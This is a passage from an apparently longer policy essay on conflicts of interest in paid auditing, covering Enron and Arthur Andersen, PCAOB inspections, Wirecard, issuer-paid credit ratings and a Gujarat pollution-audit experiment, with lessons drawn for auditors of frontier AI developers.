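The energy company Enron went bankrupt in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, collapsed the following year. In response, Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Since the early 2000s, its inspectors have examined the working papers of hundreds of company audits a year, including audits of companies that never got into trouble.

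### How Andersen audited Enron

Enron began as a pipeline business and grew into a trader of energy contracts. It needed a good credit rating to trade, so its managers worked hard to make its debts look small and its profits steady. One of their main methods was to move assets into separate entities whose accounts Enron didn't combine with its own. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), managers told directors in October 2000 that such entities held about $27 billion of Enron's $60 billion in assets.

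Accounting practice at the time let Enron keep an entity's debt off its balance sheet if an outsider controlled the entity and had put in money equal to at least 3% of its assets. An entity with $100 million of assets could therefore keep $97 million of debt off Enron's balance sheet. Some of the supposed outsiders were Enron insiders. Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran partnerships called LJM that did business with Enron, and he made at least $30 million from them, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*.

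Other entities, called the Raptors, were supposed to compensate Enron if its investments lost value. But they depended on Enron's shares to pay, so they would run short of money if the shares fell along with the investments. Enron also gave the Raptors new shares in return for a promise of later payment, and recorded the promise as an asset. A company that swaps $100 of new shares for an IOU looks $100 richer before any cash arrives. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that Andersen had advocated the Raptors' accounting before deciding that it broke the rules.

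Andersen earned about $25 million a year for auditing Enron and another $27 million for other services, and expected the total to reach about $100 million, according to a law professor whom POGO quotes. It also did internal audit work for Enron, so it was partly checking its own work. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), an inquiry by three Enron directors, found that Andersen gave "structuring advice" on deals with the LJM partnerships and on another entity, Chewco, and billed $5.7 million for this advice, according to CNN (2002).

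Andersen's staff had doubts about Enron for years. While auditing the 1997 accounts, they proposed corrections that would have cut Enron's profit from $105 million to $54 million. Enron refused, and Andersen signed anyway. Andersen's chief executive later told Congress that the sum was immaterial compared with Enron's profits in a normal year. In February 1999, Enron's audit committee heard that some of the company's accounting practices "push limits". Andersen staff raised further concerns in an internal email in February 2001, and a week later Andersen told the committee that it would approve the accounts.

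In October 2001, the press exposed the LJM deals, and correcting the Raptors' accounts cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. The three directors who investigated concluded that Andersen "did not fulfill its professional responsibilities", according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). Andersen called their inquiry a self-review meant to shift the blame. It was partly right, because one of the three, Herbert Winokur, had chaired the board's finance committee. Andersen also argued, in a statement printed as Accountancy Age's *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002* (2002), that poor business decisions had brought Enron down. Such decisions may well explain Enron's losses, but they don't explain why the accounts hid them.

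### Why the threat of ruin did not prevent it

Andersen's Houston office shredded Enron documents after learning that the SEC was investigating. In January 2002, the firm fired David Duncan, its lead partner on the audit, saying that he had ordered the shredding. The Justice Department charged the whole firm with obstructing justice in March, and many clients left. A jury convicted Andersen in June, and it stopped auditing public companies in August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

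Many people had thought an audit firm would never take such a risk. In a 1990 case, the federal judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that a client's fees could not come close to what an auditor would lose if people believed that it covered up fraud. The figures for Andersen as a whole support this: Enron's fees of $52 million a year were about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $9.3 billion. If a harsh report was certain to lose the client, and profits were proportional to revenue, then by the inequality from the first section, leniency would have been profitable only if the chance of ruin was below 52/9,300, or about 1 in 180.

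The calculation looks very different for Duncan, whose career depended on Enron. Losing the client might have hurt him about as much as being caught, which would make V and L roughly equal and put leniency in his interest whenever q was larger than p. If he thought a harsh report had a 50% chance of losing Enron and leniency had a 5% chance of exposure, he was better off being lenient. Duncan was the one who dealt with the client, although the firm's other partners bore most of the risk.

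A firm can protect itself by giving the final say to someone with no stake in the client. Andersen had a central group of technical experts, but its local partners could overrule them. One of the experts, Carl Bass, objected to several of Enron's deals. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off Enron matters in March 2001.

Past penalties also gave Andersen little reason to fear ruin. In June 2001, it paid $7 million to settle SEC charges over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company that had overstated its profits by more than $1 billion. That was less than Enron paid Andersen in two months. But Duncan may never have made such a calculation. If he had believed he was concealing a fraud, he probably would not have let the audit committee hear that the accounting pushed limits. Self-serving bias fits that episode better, though it doesn't explain the shredding.

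### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after a second huge accounting scandal, at the telecommunications company WorldCom. The act bars auditors from selling their audit clients several other services, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal audit and the design of financial computer systems. They can still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. The ban would have removed some of the $27 million in other fees that Andersen earned from Enron, but Andersen would still have had the $25 million audit fee, which alone was a strong reason to keep the client.

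The lead partner on an audit and the partner who reviews the work must now hand over to others after five years. This rule might not have helped at Enron either, because Duncan took over in 1997 and could have stayed until after the bankruptcy.

The act also makes an audit committee of independent directors responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. Managers had usually done this before, and directors should be more willing to hear bad news about managers. But Enron already had an audit committee, chaired by a former dean of Stanford's business school who had taught accounting. The committee offered Andersen the chance to speak without managers present, but took no effective action when it heard about the risky accounting. Managers can also still influence the choice of auditor. When Silicon Valley Bank's audit committee decided to invite bids from other firms, KPMG, the bank's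 auditor, asked the executives for help.

The act also requires audit firms to keep the working papers that support their opinions for at least seven years, and to have a second partner or an independent reviewer approve each report. Chief executives and chief financial officers must personally certify their company's accounts.

The biggest change was the creation of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Before 2002, accounting firms largely reviewed one another. The PCAOB registers them, writes auditing standards, inspects audits and punishes misconduct. It inspects a firm every year if the firm regularly audits more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. Most of its money comes from a compulsory levy on public companies and brokers, so it doesn't need to please audit firms. The SEC appoints its board and approves its budget.

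The audited company still pays the auditor, and its own directors still choose the firm. POGO argues that the act therefore "left auditing's fundamental problem intact". In 2011, the PCAOB considered making companies change audit firms, but dropped the idea after strong opposition from business and the profession. In 2012, Congress exempted in advance many newly listed companies from any such rule.

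### What the inspectors find

The PCAOB's main measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A deficiency", which is named after a section of its reports and means that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Across all inspected firms, the rate rose from 29% in 2020 to 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024, according to Ho (2025) in *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement*. For the four largest firms, it rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022. The latest results for the six largest firms came out in August 2026, and Ho and Flook (2026) report them firm by firm in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

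| Firm | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 17% | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY (Ernst & Young) | 46% | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 30% | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC (PricewaterhouseCoopers) | 9% | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| The four together | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 66% | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 31% | 54% | 48% | 33% |

A deficiency concerns the auditor's work, and the accounts may still be right, so these figures don't mean that 86% of BDO's clients published false accounts. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), for instance, reports three deficient audits out of 64. In one, Deloitte had tested too small a sample of a client's revenue and hadn't checked any controls over the prices used to record it. Inspectors didn't conclude that Deloitte's opinion was wrong in any of the three.

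The rates also don't measure how common bad audits are, because inspectors mostly pick audits that look risky and then review only parts of them. At Deloitte, they picked 48 of the 64 audits for risk and 12 at random, and a special team chose the other four. All three deficient audits were among the 48 picked for risk. None of the 12 random picks was deficient, which is mildly reassuring, but the sample is small. If a fifth of Deloitte's audits were deficient, a random 12 would still contain none about 7% of the time.

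Inspectors see the auditor's files and the company's public statements but have no direct access to the company's books. A forged document that fooled the auditor could therefore fool the inspectors too. They are better at spotting work that the auditor skipped.

### Whether inspections improve audits

A falling deficiency rate might only show that firms have learned what inspectors look for, so researchers have tried to find better evidence. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in America, some in countries that let the PCAOB inspect them and others in countries that refused. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect gave more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in internal controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups had looked similar before inspections began.

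*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox, 2017) found that auditors whom PCAOB inspectors had criticized for weak work on controls became more likely to report control failures at clients whose accounts were wrong. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett, 2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to surprises in companies' earnings once the PCAOB began inspecting their auditors, which suggests that investors trusted the numbers more.

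None of these studies is a randomized experiment, and countries that refused inspections may differ in other ways. Still, the three used different methods and all found that inspections helped. Clients kept paying their auditors throughout, so oversight can help even when the client pays.

Inspections can also be gamed. KPMG had poor inspection results in the mid-2010s and hired several people from the PCAOB, one of whom brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the inspectors would examine. A PCAOB employee who wanted a job at KPMG later leaked more. Senior partners used this information to have staff review and improve those audit files before the inspectors saw them. KPMG admitted the facts in 2019 and paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered widespread cheating on internal training exams.

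The leak undermined both purposes of inspection, because the results no longer showed how KPMG normally worked and auditors whose clients weren't on the list had less to fear. It also exposed a staffing problem that is hard to avoid, since the people best able to inspect audits are often the ones audit firms most want to hire.

### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. CFO Dive reported that the SEC cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million and the levy that funds it by 18.4%. The board has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, subject to the SEC's consent, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026).

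The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent 40 years at EY. In *Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at Forum for Auditors of Small Businesses*, he said that inspections should focus on firms' quality control systems, with reviews of single audits as a check. This could help inspectors find the cause of repeated mistakes, and Logothetis has said that the PCAOB might inspect more audits as a result. But someone found KPMG's careless going-concern form at Silicon Valley Bank by reading the audit file. The board has also proposed dropping a rule that would make the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

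These changes make the 2025 inspection results harder to interpret. George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) that the drop from 20% to 8% at the four largest firms is implausibly steep. He calculates about a 1 in 14,000 chance that it was luck. He also notes that the PCAOB dated all four firms' reports the same day in 2025, but spread them over nine weeks in 2026, with EY's last. He suspects that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings that its staff had proposed.

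Kramer admits that this is speculation, and there is some evidence against it. In September 2025, months before Logothetis took office, acting chair George Botic said that early results showed fewer deficiencies, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). EY attributes the improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The calculation also can't rule out that inspectors picked different kinds of audits, and the PCAOB warns against comparing years for this reason. The improvement probably began before the new board arrived, but outsiders can't tell how much of it is real, because the law keeps draft reports and firms' challenges to them secret.

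### Wirecard

The European Union adopted similar reforms, which took effect in 2016. They restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their audit clients, strengthened public oversight and required companies to change audit firms after a set period, normally ten years. Wirecard, a German payments company, shows how much a client could still hide. EY approved its accounts for about a decade before refusing, in June 2020, to sign those for 2019. Wirecard then admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist, and filed for insolvency within days.

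EY blamed an elaborate fraud involving people in several countries. But the Financial Times reported that EY had failed for three years to ask a Singapore bank directly whether it held some of the money, relying instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. Confirming cash with the bank is one of the most basic steps in an audit. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public importance.

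Wirecard shows that an auditor can skip a basic check for years even in a country with limits on consulting and a public regulator. One failure can't show that such rules are useless, though, because we don't see the frauds they prevented. The new rules also hadn't all taken effect at Wirecard. Germany had let companies keep an auditor for up to 20 years if they invited other bids, so the rules hadn't yet forced Wirecard to replace EY.

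The public overseers did badly too. After the Financial Times published allegations of fraud at Wirecard in 2019, Germany's financial regulator banned bets against the company's shares and filed a criminal complaint against the journalists. The head of the audit regulator lost his job after revealing that he had traded Wirecard shares while his agency was looking into EY's audits.

Wirecard itself paid for the investigation that did most to expose it. Under pressure from investors, its supervisory board hired KPMG to examine the allegations against the company, and in April 2020 KPMG reported that it couldn't verify much of Wirecard's business. KPMG delivered this bad news to a paying client when it had a specific question to answer and investors were waiting for the result.

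### An auditor of AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a comparable body to oversee the auditors of frontier AI developers. Its main use would be to check whether auditors did the work, which nobody can tell from a published conclusion. Inspectors who read the files could find tests that an auditor had skipped or cut short, which would raise p, the chance of exposure. But V would stay the same, because the developer could still replace a strict auditor. The body would also need the power to write standards, because inspections can't widen a standard that is too narrow.

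Writing standards for AI audits would be harder than it was for the PCAOB, which could start by adopting the accounting profession's existing standards. Its inspectors can say that a sample of invoices is too small because auditors have long-established methods for choosing samples. There is much less agreement about how much testing it takes to conclude that an AI model lacks a dangerous ability. A regulator of AI auditors would need researchers who can judge whether an auditor tried hard enough to draw that ability out, along with security specialists and people who know how to examine records and interview staff. It should also be able to rerun tests on the model itself, unlike the PCAOB's inspectors, who can't see the client's books.

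Because there are few frontier developers, a small staff could inspect every audit, and a leaked list of planned inspections, like the one KPMG used, would be worthless. But with perhaps ten audits a year, a deficiency rate would mean little, so the body would have to publish what it found in each one. It would also have to hire from a small group of experts whom developers and their auditors want too, so it would need to pay well and stop inspectors from moving straight to a firm they had inspected. A levy on developers could cover the salaries but might not protect the budget, since the SEC cut the PCAOB's budget even though it is also funded by a levy.

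## Credit rating agencies paid by bond issuers

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Like auditors, they earn most of their fees from the companies they judge. A rating is a forecast, so after some years researchers can check an agency's ratings against which bonds defaulted, and test whether the ratings depend on who pays for them. This is much harder to do with audit opinions.

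Standard & Poor's (S&P), one of the two largest agencies, grades bonds from AAA for the safest down to D for those in default. Each step on the scale is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB− or above are "investment grade" and the rest are "junk". Regulators built these grades into their rules. Many pension and money market funds could hold only highly rated bonds, and banks and insurers needed more capital to back lower-rated ones. A better grade could therefore make a bond easier to sell even if investors learned nothing new from it.

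Agencies originally charged investors. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P, the other large agency, followed in July 1974. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) notes that the change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which made it easy for one investor to buy ratings and share them with others. Under the new model, the issuer pays and everyone else can see the rating for free. In 2008, S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the amount they borrowed, which is $212,500 for a $500 million bond.

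### How banks shopped for mortgage ratings

A company that issues ordinary bonds in America has little room to shop for ratings. Moody's and S&P rate nearly all such bonds whether or not the issuer pays, because they can work from published accounts. To rate mortgage securities, however, an agency needed loan data from the investment bank selling them. The bank pooled thousands of home loans and sold the right to the payments in slices called tranches. Losses hit the bottom tranches first, so if these made up 20% of the pool, the top tranche lost nothing until the pool had lost 20% of its value. The agency used the bank's data to decide how large the bottom tranches had to be for the top tranche to deserve AAA.

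The bank could send its data to several agencies and ask each for an early indication. Suppose that for a $1 billion pool, one agency wants a 20% cushion and another wants 17%. The bank has a good reason to hire the second agency, whose grade lets it sell $830 million of AAA securities instead of $800 million. Gary Witt, a former managing director at Moody's, testified that banks threatened "all of the time" to go to a competitor. *Statement of Richard Michalek*, testimony by another former Moody's executive, describes how securities of this kind led to new and increasingly complex ones.

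The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2007–2008 financial crisis, found that Moody's gave its top grade, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Only six private-sector American companies held that grade in early 2010. Moody's downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, and by April 2010 it had cut 73% of those 2006 securities to junk. The commission called the agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown", though only six of its ten members endorsed the report, according to HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable*.

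These figures show that the ratings were badly wrong, although a downgrade isn't a default and many downgraded securities kept paying. The figures don't show how much of the error came from the fees. The securities depended on the same housing market, so one mistaken forecast of house prices could lead to thousands of downgrades.

### Three honest raters

Shopping for ratings can inflate grades even if no agency cheats. Suppose three agencies each have an equal chance of grading a security one notch too high, exactly right or one notch too low, and their errors are independent. The issuer sees all three grades but publishes only the highest.

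The published grade is too high if at least one agency errs upward. The chance that none does is (2/3)³ = 8/27, so the published grade is too high 19 times in 27, or 70% of the time. It is too low only if all three agencies err downward, which happens once in 27 times. The average error is

(19 × 1 + 7 × 0 + 1 × (−1)) / 27 = 18/27

or two-thirds of a notch too high. With two agencies the bias would be 0.44 notches, and with five it would be 0.86. Bias also grows with disagreement. If the errors were three notches instead of one, the average published grade would be two notches too high. This helps explain why shopping was a bigger danger for complicated mortgage securities than for the bonds of a well-known company.

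An investor who knew the issuer had asked three agencies could subtract two-thirds of a notch from the grade. But investors usually couldn't see how many agencies the issuer had asked. Publishing all three grades would solve this problem, because the mean and the middle grade are both right on average. From July 2005, Lehman Brothers used the middle of the three agencies' grades to decide which bonds belonged in its investment-grade index.

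When issuers shop for ratings, they also shift work toward more lenient agencies. If one of the three agencies is always a notch stricter than the others, and the issuer picks at random when grades tie, the strict agency wins about 10% of the business instead of a third. If it is a notch more lenient, it wins about 65%. An agency that starts with an optimistic model, for whatever reason, will therefore grow at the expense of more careful ones, even if its analysts believe every grade they give.

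### When S&P began charging issuers

For four years in the early 1970s, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' grades for the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's grades were lower than Moody's until S&P also began charging issuers, after which the difference disappeared.

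S&P's grades rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. This reduced the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Both agencies were grading the same bonds, so a general improvement in the bonds can't easily explain the change. S&P raised its grades only where it had more reason to please the issuer, which Jiang and colleagues measured by higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

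This is good evidence that the payer affected the grades, but it doesn't show that the new grades were less accurate. S&P may have been too strict before, and issuers who pay an agency may give it confidential information. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* examined the same period and found that more optimistic grades from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits, so some of the optimism was probably justified. The comparison also rests on one agency's switch, so anything else S&P changed in 1974 could look like an effect of the fees.

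### When Fitch became a serious competitor

Policymakers often proposed more competition as a way to fix bad ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this idea using the growth of Fitch, a smaller agency that also charged issuers. In the typical industry, Fitch produced fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn studied how the grades from Moody's and S&P changed as Fitch's share of an industry rose.

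When Fitch's share rose by 14 percentage points, those grades went up a notch for between one in nine and one in five companies, depending on the statistical controls. The grades also became less informative about bond prices and defaults. In one test, companies with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with investment-grade ratings where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. The loss of predictive power is more worrying than the higher grades, since investors could learn to adjust for a uniform increase.

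Fitch didn't enter industries at random, so something else might have made grades worse where it grew. Becker and Milbourn found that Fitch's share wasn't related to industry profits or demand for debt. Companies' accounts also predicted defaults just as well where Fitch was strong, so defaults hadn't become harder to foresee there. These checks make competition a likely cause but don't prove it. The study also provides little direct evidence about mortgage securities, where Fitch was strong early on.

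Ratings shopping can't be the main explanation either, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly all these bonds anyway. Becker and Milbourn suggest that agencies protect their reputations to earn future profits, which a new competitor reduces. In the first section's inequality, competition raises q, because the client has somewhere else to go, and lowers L, because a disgraced agency has less future profit to lose. It may also lower V, the value of keeping the client, so competition could have improved ratings instead.

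Competition improves assessments in some markets. Becker and Milbourn cite research showing that the quality of insurance company ratings improved when S&P challenged the only established agency, and that competition reduced bias among stock analysts. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found less tendency to inflate government bond ratings for market share. Stock analysts make short-term forecasts and are paid indirectly by investors, so their mistakes show up quickly and displease the people who pay them. A corporate bond may not mature for 20 years, and competition is more dangerous when the issuer pays and mistakes take a long time to show up.

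### Bad models and the alternatives to issuer-pays

The agencies' defenders can point to honest mistakes in modelling. Investment banks often collected middle tranches from many mortgage pools and repackaged them as collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), most of which again received AAA. Suppose a CDO holds 100 such tranches, each with a 10% chance of failing, and its top slice loses money only if more than 30 fail. The chance of that is far below one in a million if the failures are independent, but 10% if the tranches all fail together when house prices fall nationally. An analyst who underestimated how closely the tranches were linked could honestly rate a risky security as almost riskless.

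Many people with their own money at risk made the same mistake. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the investment bank Merrill Lynch lost billions of dollars on mortgage securities that it held and considered especially safe. Banks that had bribed the agencies for grades they knew to be false would be unlikely to keep so many of the securities.

Stories.Finance's *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* also points out that S&P was poor at correcting its old subprime grades between July 2007 and June 2009. Banks issued almost no new subprime securities in that period, so S&P had no new fees to win by keeping those grades high. This suggests that the agency lacked ability as well as good incentives. But an agency may keep defending a generous judgement after the fees stop, just as an auditor may keep defending a borderline practice it once let pass. Bad models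 and fees also aren't separate causes, since issuers who shop around for ratings give more work to the agency with the most optimistic model.

The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank that defends the issuer-pays model, points out that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years, so the agencies ranked them in roughly the right order. But the correct order was little help to a fund that bought an AAA security because it took AAA to mean almost no risk.

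Charging investors creates problems too. Investors who can get a copy of a rating for free won't pay for it, which leaves agencies less money for research. Those who do pay may not want strict grades. A fund limited to highly rated bonds can earn more if an agency gives a high grade to a risky bond with a high interest rate. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields.

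Investor-paid ratings are not reliably better than issuer-paid ones. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. S&P and Fitch both charge issuers, so the difference between them must come from something else, perhaps how much each has to lose. Investors seem to learn from comparing the two kinds of rating. Badoer, Demiroglu and James, in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, found that investors demanded higher yields when the issuer-paid rating was higher than the investor-paid one.

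As with auditors, repeat business can reward accuracy if investors stop trusting careless agencies. Becker and Milbourn cite a study which found that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest at Moody's and S&P from 1997 to 2002. However, *Is there a relationship benefit in credit ratings* (2011) found that companies with longer relationships with an agency got better ratings but did not default less often. Legal penalties came late. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017 to settle government claims over their pre-crisis ratings. By then, many of the people who had approved the ratings had collected salaries and bonuses for a decade.

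### A board to assign raters

In May 2010, while Congress was debating the Dodd-Frank financial reform act, senators Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, proposed that issuers of mortgage securities and similar products no longer choose the agency that gives the initial rating. A board under the SEC, made up mostly of investors, would assign the agency, and the issuer would still pay. The board could assign work by lottery or rotation, or give more of it to agencies with good records, but it couldn't consider the issuer's preference.

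The plan would have reduced q without needing a new source of money. Issuers could still have bought extra ratings, but investors would have had at least one rating from an agency the issuer hadn't picked. Opponents worried that agencies with a guaranteed supply of work would have little reason to improve, and that investors would treat an assigned rating as government-approved. Rewarding accuracy would answer the first objection, though the board might wait years for enough defaults to judge which agencies were accurate. The second is harder to answer, since blind trust in ratings was part of the original problem.

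The Senate passed the amendment by 64 votes to 35, but negotiators from the two houses weakened it. The final law told the SEC to study the idea for two years and then set up an assignment system unless it found a better alternative. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion in 2013. Its 2014 rules separated analysts from sales staff more strictly but still let issuers choose their agencies. Dodd-Frank also told federal regulators to remove their reliance on ratings from many of their own rules, which made a high rating less valuable to issuers. No one has tested the board on bonds, but researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat tested random assignment of pollution auditors.

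### How far the comparison with AI goes

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, warns that private AI verifiers would face the same conflict of interest as the rating agencies. The comparison with mortgage ratings is close. A few investment banks brought the agencies a large share of their mortgage deals, and a verifier of frontier AI would also depend on a few large clients. If a certificate gave legal protection, developers would want it even if nobody trusted it, much as issuers wanted AAA grades because they let regulated funds buy their securities. If verifiers competed, developers could switch between them. Like a mortgage issuer, a developer could also withhold the data that a verifier it hadn't hired would need for a thorough check.

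Shopping could be an even bigger problem in AI, because experts disagree about how to measure the risks, and the three-rater example shows that the bias grows with disagreement. AI also has no long record of failures, like that of bond defaults, to expose lenient verifiers. Suppose a strict verifier approves systems with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, and a lenient one approves systems with a 1% chance. If each covers five systems a year for ten years, the strict verifier has a 95% chance of seeing no disaster and the lenient one has a 61% chance, so both would probably have spotless records. A rating agency with 10,000 bonds would expect 10 defaults a year at the lower risk and 100 at the higher, so its leniency would be much easier to detect.

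Verifiers could build a partial track record from smaller failures. A second team could test the same model and count the security holes or dangerous abilities that the first team missed. This would show which verifiers are good at finding known kinds of problems, but would be a weaker guide to the chance of a rare catastrophe. Bond buyers can also demand a higher interest rate when they distrust a rating, whereas people whom an AI system might harm often have no contract with its developer and so can't charge it for the extra risk.

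Disclosure rules can partly fix the problem of developers shopping for high grades, even without a record of disasters. If developers had to disclose every verifier they approached and every result they received, including preliminary ones, outsiders could see the low grades as well as the high one. The rules would have to cover informal conversations too, because otherwise a developer could ask how strict a verifier planned to be before formally requesting an assessment.

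## The Gujarat experiment on who pays the auditor

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required yearly outside audits of many of its more polluting plants since 1996. Originally, the plants chose and paid their auditors. In 2009, four economists and the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, took that choice away from a random half of the plants in two regions. Independent engineers then checked the auditors' readings against the actual pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the results, which are the most direct evidence that changing how auditors are hired and paid changes what they report.

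### How the old audits worked

The audits began after farmers sued the state government in 1995 for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a follow-up by 3ie, a non-profit that helped fund the trial. In response, the Gujarat High Court ordered private audits on top of the board's own inspections. An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent the results to the plant and the board.

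The rules looked strict. Each audit team needed four qualified members and a new certificate every two years, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, so Gujarat already had the compulsory rotation that Senate staff want for American companies.

But the prices suggested that many auditors weren't doing the work. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, and auditors and plants told the researchers a report could cost as little as $200. Proper sampling and laboratory tests at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about $800. The board assumed the reports were inaccurate and barely reviewed them. Manufacturers then asked the court to scrap the scheme because the board never used the reports. The court refused in 2010 and, according to a teaching case from Harvard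 Kennedy School (2016), told the board to make sure the data "does not collect dust in the archives of the office".

### What the researchers changed

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system for two years and left the other 240 in the old one.

In the new system, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. They paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund they had raised for the study, so the plant paid nothing. Engineers from independent colleges also made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within two weeks. They measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same technology.

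In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter earned $800, and the least accurate quarter earned $700, which kept the average at $900.

Re-measuring a fifth of the readings is enough to worry an auditor who often invents them. The chance that someone would check at least one invented reading was 20% for an auditor who invented one and 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰) for an auditor who invented ten.

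Near the end of the second year, the engineers re-measured pollution at a sample of plants in the old system too, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

### Readings just under the limit

The clearest sign of invented data was in the readings for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit and that 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. An auditor who writes down a reading without measuring anything has reason to choose one just under the limit, because the plant then passes without looking suspiciously clean.

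| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to engineers | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants within the limits, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings for all pollutants within the limits, according to engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Readings that auditors falsely passed | 29% | 5% |

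The new system therefore reduced false passes by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many particulate readings just under the limit.

Part of the gap could have arisen even if the auditors were honest, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters properly that day, whereas the engineers arrived unannounced. But plants knew the auditors' dates in both systems, so this can't explain why the gap was so much smaller in the new one.

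Some audit firms, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, worked in both systems at once. They passed readings 18 percentage points less often in the new system, so the terms of the job changed how they reported. Better auditors might also have volunteered for the new system, but that would not explain a difference within the same firms.

The old system in Gujarat was unusually easy to improve on, because auditors were selling reports for less than the cost of the tests. KPMG's audit of Silicon Valley Bank was flawed, but its staff did a great deal of real work on it. We therefore can't use the 80% drop in false reports in Gujarat to predict what the same reform would do to bank audits.

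### Cleaner plants and the cost

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants in the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' research network, reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

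The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. When the board's own inspectors found a plant polluting at less than 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70% of cases. Accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to punish the violations they revealed.

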